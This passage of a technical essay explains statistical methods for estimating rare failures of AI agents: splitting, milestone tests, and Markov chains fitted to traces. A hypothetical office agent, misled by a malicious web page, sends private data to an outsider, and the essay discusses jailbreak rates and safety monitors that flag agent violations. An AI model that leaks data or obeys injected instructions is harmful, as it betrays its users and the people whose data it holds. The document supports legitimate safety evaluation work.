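Suppose that a run must reach a series of levels L<sub>1</sub>, L<sub>2</sub>, …, L<sub>K</sub> in order, and that the last one is the failure state. The failure probability is then a product of conditional probabilities:

$$p=\Pr(L_1)\times\Pr(L_2\mid L_1)\times\cdots\times\Pr(L_K\mid L_{K-1})$$

*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) gives the same formula for a score that has to pass a series of rising thresholds L<sub>1</sub>, L<sub>2</sub>, and so on. The tester starts M runs from the beginning and stops each one when it reaches L<sub>1</sub> or ends. The tester saves the state of each run that reached L<sub>1</sub>, starts M new runs from copies of those states, and counts how many reach L<sub>2</sub>. The tester repeats this up to the last threshold. If S<sub>k</sub> of the M runs pass stage k, the estimate is the product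 of the fractions S<sub>k</sub>/M.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which applies the method to failures of networks, gives the approximate squared relative error when the runs in each stage are independent:

$$\sum_{k}\frac{1-p_k}{p_k M}$$

The office agent's stages have chances of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, so the sum is (9 + 99 + 99)/M = 207/M. A relative error of 10% requires M = 20,700.

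| Stage of the office agent | Chance of passing | Partial runs | Expected to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working to Has private data | 0.1 | 20,700 | 2,070 |
| Has private data to Draft to outsider | 0.01 | 20,700 | 207 |
| Draft to outsider to Sent | 0.01 | 20,700 | 207 |

The test takes about 62,000 partial runs of ten steps each, or 620,000 steps, compared with 110 million for direct sampling. Importance sampling needed only about 12,000, but its proposal was nearly ideal and its weights had no noise. Giving the easy first stage fewer runs than the other two would cut the total to about 52,000 partial runs.

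The formula treats the partial runs as independent, but copies of the same saved state share a history. This makes no difference for the office agent, because every run in the same control state has the same chance of failing. For a real agent, that chance may also depend on the run's earlier steps. Suppose that only 1 in 1,000 of the runs that open private data do so because of instructions on a malicious web page, and that only these runs can go on to fail. The 2,070 saved states would then include about two such runs on average, and none in 13% of tests. The relative error would be at least 70%, however many copies of each state the tester ran.

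Splitting does not make an unforeseen route to failure any rarer, but such a route is also still hard to find. In the variant of the office agent that can also share a file through a public link, the 20,700 runs of the first stage have about a 10% chance of producing a failure by that route, compared with 0.35% for the 700 runs of importance sampling. If one appears, it adds 4.8 per 100,000 to the estimate. If none does, the tester will report about half the true rate.

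### Restarting an agent from where it stood

Splitting works only if the tester can resume a run from the middle and continue it with fresh randomness. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) requires each checkpoint to store all the simulator state needed for a restart. For an agent, this means the exact text of its history and the exact state of its environment.

The model's state is easy to copy because its next response depends only on the text in its context, but the environment is harder to copy. In the last stage of the office agent's test, about 100 copies start from each of 207 drafts, and each copy needs its own mailbox. If the copies shared one, the first to delete the draft would change what the others could do. A tester can run the agent in isolated machines and copy the whole machine at each checkpoint, but can't rewind a live web service. Simulated tools are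 easier to copy, though they introduce the errors that replay studies found.

The tester uses the control states only to decide when to save a run. The saved copy contains the exact state, so splitting doesn't lose the information that the labels omit. For example, if an agent opened the payroll file following instructions on a malicious page, its copies continue with that page in their history. The tester doesn't need to list the agent's possible states or know the probability of any token, so a customer of a closed model could use splitting if the provider lets them resend the complete history, including any hidden reasoning the model would read again.

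### Measuring how close a run is to failure

The levels come from a score that measures progress towards failure. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) describes the choice of this score as the main factor in how efficient splitting is. Most runs never reach the next level if the levels are too far apart, and the extra stopping and copying outweigh the benefit if they are too close.

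When there is an explicit model of the system, a program can score each state by searching backwards from the failure and counting the transitions needed to reach it. The office agent is three transitions from failure in Working, two in Has private data and one in Draft to outsider. But this count can miss important information. Dengler and colleagues give the example of a power system with a backup supply and a grid connection, which fails only if the two go down in a certain order. How close it is to failing depends on which parts are working and when each is due to break. Similarly, two agents that hold the same private file may differ greatly in how close they are to failing.

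The tester can fix the levels in advance or set them during the test. In adaptive multilevel splitting, a program runs a batch, ranks the runs by score and sets the next level so that a fixed share of them pass, such as the top tenth. If the office agent's failure split into five stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance of being passed, 22,500 partial runs would give a relative error of 10%, about a third of the number in the table. Its actual stages can't be divided this way, because 99% of the runs that hold private data end with the same score and the other 1% jump to a draft in a single step, so no level selects the top tenth. For a real agent, a tester might find intermediate signs to score, such as looking up an outside address.

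The ideal score is the probability of eventual failure from the current state, which the ideal proposal also requires. Splitting tolerates errors in this probability better, because the score only has to separate runs that are more likely to fail from the rest, and an inaccurate score does not bias the estimate.

### Splitting replies while a model writes them

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from physical simulation to text. The program generates N replies in parallel, each starting with a weight of 1/N. At set checkpoints, it sorts the unfinished replies into bins by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies replies in sparse bins and drops some from crowded ones, so that about the same number continue from each occupied bin. The replies that continue from a bin share its total weight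 equally. The estimated failure rate is the combined weight of the finished replies that count as failures.

This estimate is correct on average however the bins are formed, but its variance depends heavily on the choice of bins. One test used TinyStories-33M, a small story-writing model, with a prompt for which a classifier scored about 1.24 in 100,000 stories as toxic. Binning by the toxicity score of the unfinished story took about 2.6 times as many samples as direct sampling for the same accuracy, and random bins took more than five times as many. The toxicity score is not very informative early in a story, so Liu and colleagues binned by the model's internal activations at the early checkpoints and by the toxicity score later. The best version of this needed about half as many samples as direct sampling.

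Liu and colleagues also compared their method with two that learn a proposal: the steering method from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* and twisted sequential Monte Carlo from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models* (2024). Twisted sequential Monte Carlo trains a "twist function" to estimate from the text so far how much of the target quantity to expect later, and concentrates computation on promising partial texts. The average estimates of the best weighted-ensemble versions were within about 4% of the reference probability, while those of twisted sequential Monte Carlo and steering were off by 10.5% and 34.7%. But the reference came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million, so its relative error is about 28%, and the differences between methods could be due to chance.

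Across repeated estimates from 14,336 samples each, the standard deviation was 2.0 per 100,000 for the best weighted ensemble, 3.7 for steering and 4.3 for twisted sequential Monte Carlo. It would have been about 2.9 for direct sampling. On this prompt, only the weighted ensemble had a lower standard deviation than direct sampling, and it was still larger than the probability being estimated.

A second test measured how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests, using 1,024 samples per estimate. Across three categories, the weighted ensemble was off by 14 to 26%, and the other two methods by 31 to 129%. These failures were common, occurring in 0.25% to 3.8% of replies. In the two most common categories, counting failures in 1,024 replies would have given estimates that varied about as little as the weighted ensemble's.

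The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold so that more than six times as many stories counted as failures, then recomputed the estimates from the same samples. The versions of the weighted ensemble that used activations were off by 1 to 2%. Both proposal-based methods gave estimates about 60% too low, because a proposal trained to produce extremely toxic stories rarely produces mildly toxic ones. The weighted ensemble would help operators who often revise what they count as a failure.

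Four of the same researchers, Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng, had published an adaptive multilevel version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo in August 2026. Liu and colleagues group it with methods that build or learn a proposal, so, like importance sampling, it has to correct for altered sampling.

### Splitting by severity and by activations

Splitting can also start from finished replies. Eshra and colleagues place prompts and replies on a scale of severity. Their method, RARETRAP, uses the samples to set increasingly severe thresholds and stops adding thresholds once the next would reach the target. It produces a probability and examples of prompts and replies at each level, which show a developer what they look like as they approach a failure.

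Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the model's internal activations instead of its text. They used ARC's test of how often small models produce a particular token when given random input. Activations can change gradually, while text changes one token at a time, so it is easier to move towards a rare outcome in small steps.

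Their score is the margin by which the target token leads every other token, so the event occurs when the margin reaches zero. At each level, the method discards the activations with the lowest margins and copies the rest. An exact copy would always give the same result, so a random walk moves each copy a little. The walk follows a distribution that the researchers fitted to ordinary activations, and rejects any move that falls below the current level. The estimate therefore describes the fitted distribution, which may differ from the real one in the rare region of interest. The researchers traced some severe underestimates to this mismatch.

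They also proposed a new way to judge such estimates. ARC needed its fitted-curve adjustment partly because its loss becomes infinite when an estimate is zero. For a true probability q and an estimate p, Parulekar and Liu's loss is

$$B(q\mid p)=\int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

A small ε keeps the loss finite at p = 0. Multiplying the loss by q<sup>α−2</sup> makes the penalty for a tenfold error about the same whether the probability is 1 in a billion or 1 in 100,000. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. If ε is negligible, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate equals that for a tenfold overestimate at α = 1.5 and is 4.8 times as large at α = 2.

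The choice of α changed the ranking. At α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models. On the two-layer model, it tied with ARC's better extrapolation method, which pairs up parts of different activations. At α = 2, the extrapolation method did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. ARC's two forms of importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. A developer deciding whether to release an agent may well prefer a method that overestimates, but should know that this is why it scored better.

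### Estimating a rate for a whole population of users

For many failures, nobody can define a score by hand. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns one from labelled examples. A model turns each input into a vector, and the score measures how close that vector is to the vectors of known failures. SCARCE then sets the levels from the scores, as in adaptive splitting. On images of handwritten digits, where direct sampling could measure the true failure rate, the average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than with a conventional score.

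They then applied the method to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety policy. They wanted to estimate the chance of a violation per turn when a fraction η of users are attackers. If attackers succeeded in 10% of turns and other users never caused a violation, η = 0.001 would give a rate of 1 violation per 10,000 turns. The vectors came from the internal activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that judges whether text is safe.

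High scores do not coincide exactly with violations, so Wang and colleagues estimate the probability of a high-scoring region A and correct it to get the probability of a true violation T:

$$\Pr(T)=\Pr(A)\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the region made up of violations, and recall is the share of violations that fall inside it. On the labelled data, this formula returns the share of violations, so it gives new information only if precision and recall stay the same in new traffic. Precision falls when attackers become rarer, because ordinary requests make up more of the region. The researchers identify this leakage of harmless requests into the region as the main error at small η.

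For η of at least 0.001, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average over five turns of conversation. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so this result can't show that the estimates are accurate to within 2.6%. On a different style of attack, the error was 2.93% after the researchers refitted the correction with new labels.

Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds whichever level a tester stops at. Under their assumptions, the running estimate is at least 20 times the corresponding true probability in at most 5% of tests. The guarantee limits only overestimates, but underestimates are the greater worry for a safety decision.

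None of these language-model experiments split the runs of an agent that uses tools, so the efficiency of splitting on real agents remains unmeasured.

### Milestone tests from prepared states

Sometimes no run gets past an early stage, so there are no later states to copy. A tester can then build those states by hand. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues introduced this milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), where they divided a dangerous task into milestones and ran the agent a few times from a prepared state at the start of each one.

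*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examines one of those tests, "Implement paper", which has four milestones. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues assumed that the four success probabilities were independent and that every value was equally likely beforehand. They concluded with 97.5% credibility that the probability of completing the whole task was below 1 in 2,700. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have supported a bound of only about 1 in 11.

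Such a bound applies to one trial, but a deployed agent may try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues ask what a test record with only failed attempts, which they call a clean sheet, implies about a campaign of B attempts, each at one milestone. The answer depends on what a failed attempt erases.

If a failure sends the agent back to the beginning (full reset), the agent needs k successes in a row to pass k milestones. If it keeps every milestone it has passed (full retention), the k successes can be spread over the whole campaign. With success probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>k</sub>, the chance of completing the task is at most

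$$(B-k+1)\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i\ \text{ under full reset,}\qquad \binom{B}{k}\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i\ \text{ under full retention.}$$

A streak of k successes can begin at any of B − k + 1 attempts, while k successes that need not be consecutive can fall on any k of the B attempts. The probability of each arrangement is at most the product of the success probabilities, and adding these probabilities over all arrangements gives the bound in each case.

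In the example with four milestones and ten failures at each, the bound is the highest risk still compatible with 40 failures at 97.5% confidence. The risk is highest when the four probabilities are equal. Then (1 − p)<sup>40</sup> = 1/40, so p is about 0.088 and the product of the four is about 1 in 16,600. Under full reset, the bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a more exact computer-assisted calculation extends this to 185. Under full retention, an exact calculation shows that the limit is only 10 attempts.

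The gap grows with the length of the campaign. To show with the same confidence that the risk of completing four milestones within a million attempts is at most 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 1,200 failed tests under full reset and about 16 million under full retention. An agent that can save its work, write notes for itself or keep stolen credentials is closer to full retention, so a tester who assumes full reset may greatly underestimate the risk.

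### Where to spend the tests

Many agents are between these extremes because they save progress at checkpoints. A failure returns the agent to the last checkpoint, and the milestones between two checkpoints form a segment. Completing a segment of ℓ milestones takes about 1/p<sup>ℓ</sup> attempts if each milestone has the same small success probability p.

Suppose p is 0.01, the agent has 10,000 attempts, and the task has one segment with a single milestone and another with three. The short segment takes about 100 attempts, so the agent is nearly certain to complete it. The long one takes about a million, so the chance of completing it is about 1%. Failed tests on the short segment would add almost nothing to the bound. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, as the risk becomes very small, the most efficient test leaves out segments that the agent will almost surely complete and divides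 its runs equally among the milestones of the others. A segment between these two cases should still get some tests, but fewer per milestone than the long one.

Dividing tests unevenly among milestones is wasteful because a milestone with few tests could have a high success probability and still be consistent with the results. With four milestones in one segment, 40 failed tests split 25, 5, 5 and 5 give a bound about three times as high as 40 split evenly. Equal shares are best in the limit of many tests, but in a small test the best division may be somewhat uneven. The bound applies only if every test fails. If any test succeeds, the tester needs a different calculation, chosen before testing begins.

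### When the stages succeed together

Multiplying the stage probabilities assumes that success at one stage does not make success at the next more likely than the tests indicate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose a hidden factor is present in a fraction r of campaigns, and every attempt succeeds when it is present and fails when it is absent. Tests from prepared states will measure a success rate of r at each of two milestones, so the product is r<sup>2</sup>, but the true chance of completing both is r. If r is 1%, the product is 1 in 10,000 and the true chance is 1 in 100.

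For an agent, the hidden factor could be a malicious instruction read early in the run, or a user who has talked it out of its usual caution. Suppose a tester runs 46 tests at each of the office agent's three stages, 138 in all, and every test fails. A tester who assumes the stage probabilities can be multiplied can bound the chance that a run passes all three stages at 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, the same bound takes about 300,000 complete runs. But if a hidden factor can make the stages succeed together, and each test draws that factor afresh, the 138 failures support a bound of only about 2%, no better than 138 complete runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that a 2020 result by Bishop and Povyakalo on testing software components has the same consequence, that testing components separately gains nothing over testing the whole system when they may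 fail together in any way.

Splitting handles this case better. If a malicious page caused the agent to pass the first stage, the page is in the saved state, and every copy starts with it. In the counterexample, a fraction r of runs would pass the first milestone and all of their copies would pass the second, so the estimate would be r. The advantage disappears if the hidden factor is outside the saved state, such as a live attacker who is gone when the copies run.

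Milestone tests also assume that prepared states are no harder for the agent than the ones it would reach by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and their test does not check it. A prepared state may be easier because an expert has set it up neatly and left out the agent's earlier mistakes, in which case the risk estimate is too high. A prepared state may also be harder, because the agent lacks the notes and context it would have gathered on the way, or because it recognises an artificial situation and behaves more cautiously. Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task. Where an agent reaches a milestone unaided, a tester can check the assumption by comparing its success rate from those states with its rate from prepared ones. However, the tester most needs this comparison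 for the later milestones, which no run reaches.

The bound also requires that the agent can't skip a milestone, improve with practice or reach the failure by another route, such as the office agent's public link.

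## Markov chains fitted to agent traces

Splitting and milestone tests need new runs that begin partway through a task, but developers often already have thousands of ordinary traces that show how often an agent passes from one stage to the next. A tester can fit a Markov chain to these traces to estimate the transition probabilities, then use matrix algebra to calculate the chance of reaching the failure state. This requires only the traces and a rule for labelling them, not access to the model.

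### From traces to a transition matrix

The tester first assigns a control state to every step of every trace. Some testers write the labelling rule by hand. For example, a rule might assign the label "Has private data" to every step after the agent first reads a payroll file. Other testers let a program group similar steps. Either way, the chain is a good model only if steps with the same label lead to similar futures.

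The tester then counts the transitions in all the traces. Let c<sub>ij</sub> be the number of transitions from state i to state j, and c<sub>i</sub> the total number out of state i. The estimated probability of moving from i to j is c<sub>ij</sub>/c<sub>i</sub>. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the value that makes the observed traces most probable.

Suppose a tester labels a million complete runs of the office agent, and every count happens to equal its expected value.

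| Present state | Transitions out | Stayed put | Moved closer to failure | Went to Done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Has private data | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Draft to outsider | 10,000 | 9,000 | 10 | 990 |

Dividing each row by its total recovers the agent's true transition probabilities. The tester splits them into two matrices. Q holds the probabilities of moving between the three transient states, and R holds the probabilities of moving from a transient state to Sent (first column) or Done (second column):

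$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.01&0\\0&0.9&0.001\\0&0&0.9\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.09\\0&0.099\\0.001&0.099\end{pmatrix}$$

### The fundamental matrix and finite horizons

The entry of Q<sup>t</sup> in row i and column j is the probability that a run now in state i will be in state j after t steps. Adding these probabilities over all t gives the expected number of steps that the run spends in j. The sum is a geometric series of matrices, and its total is the fundamental matrix:

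$$N=I+Q+Q^2+\cdots=(I-Q)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}10&1&0.01\\0&10&0.1\\0&0&10\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row shows that a run starting in Working spends, on average, 10 steps there, 1 step in Has private data and 0.01 steps in Draft to outsider. Multiplying the expected number of steps in each state by the chance of an exit at each step gives the probability of ending in each absorbing state:

$$NR=\begin{pmatrix}0.00001&0.99999\\0.0001&0.9999\\0.01&0.99\end{pmatrix}$$

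The top left entry is the failure probability, 1 in 100,000. To count only failures within h steps, the tester stops the series after h terms:

$$(I+Q+\cdots+Q^{h-1})R=(I-Q^h)NR$$

Raising the full five-state transition matrix to the power h and reading off the entry for Working and Sent gives the same number. For the office agent, both calculations match the earlier figures, such as 0.59 in 100,000 for a limit of 30 steps.

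### Why the fit reproduces the raw frequency

The table contains ten failures in a million runs, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the fitted chain's estimate. The chain's failure probability always equals the fraction of runs that failed if all runs are complete and the tester has not adjusted the counts.

To prove this, let n be the number of runs, k the number that failed, and s<sub>j</sub> the number that started in state j. Every visit to a transient state j is either the start of a run or the result of a transition from some transient state, and staying put counts as a new visit. A complete run always leaves a transient state again, so the number of visits to j equals c<sub>j</sub>, and

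$$c_j=s_j+\sum_i c_{ij}=s_j+\sum_i c_i\,Q_{ij}$$

Dividing by n turns c<sub>j</sub> into the average number of visits per run, v<sub>j</sub>, and s<sub>j</sub> into the share of runs that start in j, μ<sub>j</sub>. In matrix form,

$$v=\mu+vQ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\mu(I-Q)^{-1}=\mu N$$

The inverse exists because each state in the traces leads, through observed transitions, to the end of some run. The expected visits in the fitted chain are therefore the same as the average visits in the traces. If r is the column of R for the failure state F, the chain's failure probability is

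$$\mu N r=\sum_i v_i\,r_i=\sum_i\frac{c_i}{n}\cdot\frac{c_{iF}}{c_i}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_{iF}=\frac{k}{n}$$

The proof holds for any choice of labels, even if the agent does not behave like a Markov chain. It also implies that the fitted chain's estimate has the same relative error as a direct count of the same runs.

If no run failed, every entry in the failure column is zero, and so is the chain's answer, just as with a direct count.

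### What a fitted chain adds

After fitting the chain once, a tester can calculate quantities that the raw frequency doesn't give. For example, they can calculate how the failure probability changes with the step limit, including for limits longer than the runs in the data.

The chain also gives the probability of failure from each state, which can serve as a warning during a run. The office agent's chance of failure is 1 in 100,000 from the Working state, 1 in 10,000 once it has private data and 1 in 100 once it has opened a draft to an outsider. A monitor that paused every run at this last point would stop about 1,000 of a day's million runs, ten of which would otherwise have failed.

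The warning can be informative even for a state that no failing run has passed through. Suppose 500 runs opened a customer list, 10 of them went on to draft an email to an outsider, and none failed. Counting failures among those 500 runs gives a risk of zero. The chain multiplies their 2% chance of reaching a draft by the 1% chance of failure from a draft, estimated from all the other runs, and gives a risk of 1 in 5,000.

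A Markov chain can also be fitted to incomplete runs. If a tester stops every run of the office agent after 10 steps, a direct count gives a failure rate about fourteen times too low. A chain fitted to the same runs gives about the right rate on average, because each run still provides data on the steps before it stopped. The estimate is noisy, though, because a million such runs contain only 0.7 failures on average. About half of all tests of this size would contain no failures and give an estimate of zero.

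A tester can avoid this problem by adding runs that start in later states. The 62,000 partial runs from the splitting test would provide enough transitions from each state for a relative error of 10%. The estimate from the fitted chain would then be the product of the same three fractions used in splitting.

Finally, a developer can change a transition and recalculate the failure probability. Suppose a new email template takes the office agent straight from Working to a draft containing private data, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per step. The agent spends ten steps in Working and fails in 1% of runs that reach a draft, so the template adds 10 × 0.0001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, to the failure probability, which doubles it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* derives a general formula for such small changes and recommends using it to decide which changes need a new test. The calculation assumes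 that the template changes nothing else, but a language model may behave differently throughout a run when one of its tools changes.

All these uses depend on the Markov assumption, even though the overall failure rate does not. For example, if the office agent always spent exactly ten steps in each state and then moved to the other states with the same relative chances as before, the counts in the table and the fitted chain would be the same on average. No run could fail before step 30, but the chain would still give a probability of 0.57 in 100,000 of failing within 29 steps.

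### What smoothing does to a rare probability

Traces rarely contain every transition that an agent could make. Many programs therefore add a small count to every possible transition, including those that never occurred, so that none has an estimated probability of zero. Statisticians call this smoothing. With an added count of α and S possible next states, the estimate becomes

$$\hat P_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}+\alpha}{c_i+\alpha S}$$

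Adding one (α = 1) is common, and does little harm to frequent transitions. For a rare failure it can determine the answer.

In 1,000 runs of the office agent, the expected counts are a thousandth of those in the table. If we add one to the count of each of the five transitions from each transient state, the fitted chain gives a failure probability of about 2.6 in 1,000, about 250 times the true value. Most of this probability comes from transitions the agent can never make. The direct jump from Working to Sent contributes about 1.0 in 1,000, and the jump from Has private data to Sent contributes nearly as much.

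Each count added to the failure column acts as an imaginary failure. A state with c<sub>i</sub> visits in n runs has c<sub>i</sub>/n visits per run, and smoothing adds a failure probability of about α/c<sub>i</sub> to each visit, so the state contributes about α/n per run however often the agent visits it. With m transient states, the smoothed estimate is roughly

$$\frac{k}{n}+\frac{m\,\alpha}{n}$$

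For the office agent, the second term is 3 in 1,000. The exact result is slightly lower because the draft state has only ten visits, so the five added counts noticeably dilute its row.

The second term depends on how many labels the tester uses. With 25 transient states instead of three, 1,000 runs without a failure would give an estimate of about 25 in 1,000. A smaller α reduces the error, but the estimate then depends on the choice of α. With three transient states and 1,000 runs, smoothing at α = 0.01 still adds about 3 in 100,000, three times the office agent's true rate. To keep the error from add-one smoothing below 10% of the true rate, the tester needs about three million runs with three transient states and 25 million with 25.

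A tester might instead add counts only to transitions that seem possible. If the tester knows that the office agent can only stay put, move one stage closer to failure or finish, adding one to the count of each of these transitions gives an estimate of about 67 in 100,000. This estimate is still 67 times too high, mainly because one added failure is a large fraction of ten visits to the draft state.

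### A chain with no way to finish

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) fitted Markov chains to 357 traces of an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The agent attempted 40 tasks in a simulated environment, with 5 to 10 runs of each, and the traces averaged 8.3 steps. The chains were meant to monitor the agent and stop it before it does harm. Other researchers have built similar monitors, such as ProbGuard, which also learns a chain from traces.

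Their labels combine three facts about a run: the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. This gives 60 combinations, which twelve rules sort into five risk levels called Safe, Mild, Elevated, Critical and Violated. For example, a run is Violated if the agent has read sensitive data and used the network in a way it can't reverse. Fixed rules labelled 85% of steps, and a second language model labelled the rest.

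The violation rate varied greatly between the four types of task.

| Type of task | Traces | Traces with a violation | Fitted chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 (3%) | below 5% from every level |
| System administration | 90 | 4 (4%) | below 5% from every level |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 (80%) | 56 to 67% |
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 (100%) | 85.1% from Mild, 96.9% from Elevated |

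These rates come from a stress test in which Dhodapkar and Pishori built opportunities for a violation into every scenario. Their labels record only that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, not what the email contained, so some violations may have been harmless.

They report that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs unsupervised. This is because Violated is the chain's only absorbing state and can be reached from every other level. Any finite chain with these properties reaches its absorbing state with probability 1, even if the chance of a violation at each step is one in a billion. They attribute the result to the design of the labels, in which data exposure and tool power can rise but never fall, but that rule alone would allow an agent to stay at one level forever.

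The chain has no state for finishing a task safely, so the counts omitted the last transition of every run that ended without a violation. Deleting the Done column from the office agent's table would also remove these transitions. The fitted chain would then be certain to reach the state for sending private data to an outsider, after about 1,900 steps on average, although the agent sends such data in only 1 of 100,000 runs.

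In the traces, 186 of 357 runs (52%) contained a violation. If the fitted chain had a state for finishing safely, it would give about the same figure, as the proof above shows. Dhodapkar and Pishori say that agents complete their tasks and stop, so the probability of a violation within a realistic number of steps matters more than the long-run probability. Under the published matrix, a run that starts at Safe has a 44% chance of a violation within 8 steps, 53% within 10 and over 99.9% within 100, though the longest trace had only 25 steps. Even the shorter forecasts apply only to runs that continue for the full number of steps, because the chain doesn't allow for a run ending sooner.

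### How much the monitor's warnings depend on the chain

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor uses a separate chain for each type of task and raises an alarm when the chance of a violation in the next few steps passes a threshold. They tested it on 72 held-out traces. It flagged 36 of the 38 traces with a violation (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and 4 of the 34 without one (11.8%). The 95% intervals are 83 to 99% for detection and 5 to 27% for false alarms. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the safe traces.

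A much simpler monitor, which flagged every data-handling and communication task before its first step and ignored everything else, would have separated violations from safe traces about as well. On the full set of 357 traces, it would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe traces (11.7%). The chain's advantage is that it can wait until a run becomes dangerous before interrupting it. Its detection figures are weak evidence that it can tell which runs of a given type of task will go wrong.

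The false-alarm rate would also be far too high for a rare failure. A monitor with the same rate on the office agent would interrupt about 118,000 of the agent's million daily runs to catch at most ten failures.

### Checking a fit before using it

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents a more careful procedure, TraceToChain. It turns each step of a trace into a list of numbers that describe features such as the type of tool and whether the step was a retry. A clustering algorithm then groups similar steps into states, using the number of groups that gives the clearest separation. Finally, TraceToChain counts the transitions between states, adds one to each count, and applies two tests.

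The first test checks whether the previous state, as well as the present one, helps to predict the next. The program fits a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two, and compares it with the first-order chain. Extra history always improves the fit to the data used, so the program compares the chains by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises each additional parameter. The second test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the number that the chain predicts, by measuring the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The program accepts the chain only if it passes both tests.

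The two tests detect different problems. On 15 sets of artificial traces with second-order memory, the run-length test rejected none and the AIC test rejected all. Both tests accepted all 30 sets that came from a true first-order chain.

TraceToChain also reports an interval for each transition probability, either by resampling the traces or from a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every set of probabilities as equally likely. For a rare failure, that starting assumption can produce an interval that excludes the true value. If ten visits to the office agent's draft state produced no failure, the Bayesian 95% interval for the chance of sending the email at each step would be about 0.18% to 23%, which is entirely above the true value of 0.1%.

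The main experiment used artificial traces in the style of seven agent frameworks. For each framework, the researchers generated 400 traces from a known absorbing chain, added noise to the features, fitted a new chain to half of the traces and compared it with the other half. They measured the gap between the predicted and observed shares of runs that had succeeded at every horizon up to 50 steps, and the largest gap for any framework was 0.053. The observed share comes from only 200 traces, so its standard error is up to 0.035, and the fits were about as good as a test of this size could show. Because the traces came from a Markov chain, the experiment shows that the program can recover one but doesn't show that real agents behave like one. The researchers left traces from real benchmarks for later work.

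An error of 0.053 is also too large to test an estimate of 1 in 100,000. If that were the true failure probability, a chain that gave zero and a chain that gave 5%, which is 5,000 times the true value, would both be within 0.053 of it. The test of run lengths uses only successful runs, so it does not cover failures. Checking a forecast of 1 in 100,000 on new runs would take as many runs as counting failures directly.

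### Memory that the labels miss

Dhodapkar and Pishori also tested the Markov assumption and rejected it (p < 0.001). Their first-order chain predicted the next risk level correctly 75.3% of the time, a second-order chain 81.6% and a third-order chain 83.6%. They kept the first-order chain because it was simpler and a second-order monitor gave identical results on the 72 test traces. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a monitor of common violations, but it is not evidence that the chain's probabilities are accurate, because two monitors can raise the same alarms from quite different estimates.

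Another check compares the chain's predictions over several steps with the observed transitions. In a Markov chain, the matrix of two-step transition probabilities is the square of the one-step matrix. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies this check to sequences of states inferred from reasoning models, and compares the mismatch with that of randomly ordered sequences. The results supported a first-order chain in most cases, but the states were not the steps of a tool-using agent.

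Two steps may be too few to expose the problem. For the version of the office agent that always spends exactly ten steps in each state, the chance that it is still in the same state two steps later is 0.80, and the chain predicts 0.81, the square of the fitted probability of staying. The chance that it is still there after ten steps is zero, but the chain predicts 0.35.

Differences between tasks can also look like memory. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a constant 0.2 probability of finishing at each step, and the other half have a constant 0.05 probability. The average chance of finishing is 0.125 at the first step but falls to about 0.055 for runs that have lasted 20 steps, because nearly all of those are the slower kind of task.

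The pooled chain in SAFETYDRIFT gives a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps from the Mild level and only 29.5% from Critical, which is supposed to be more dangerous. Runs at Mild came disproportionately from communication tasks, which always ended in a violation. When Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate chain to each type of task, the risk rose with the level, as expected.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same confusion affects estimates of how an agent's chance of failing changes during a task. Several analysts had concluded that this chance falls as a task goes on, based on METR's data on success at tasks of different lengths. Zhao proves that tasks with constant but different failure rates can produce the same curves of success against task length. Repeated runs of each task help separate the two explanations, because when tasks differ in difficulty,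 runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao analyzed METR's repeated runs and found no model for which they clearly supported a falling rate, under assumptions that can't be checked against the data.

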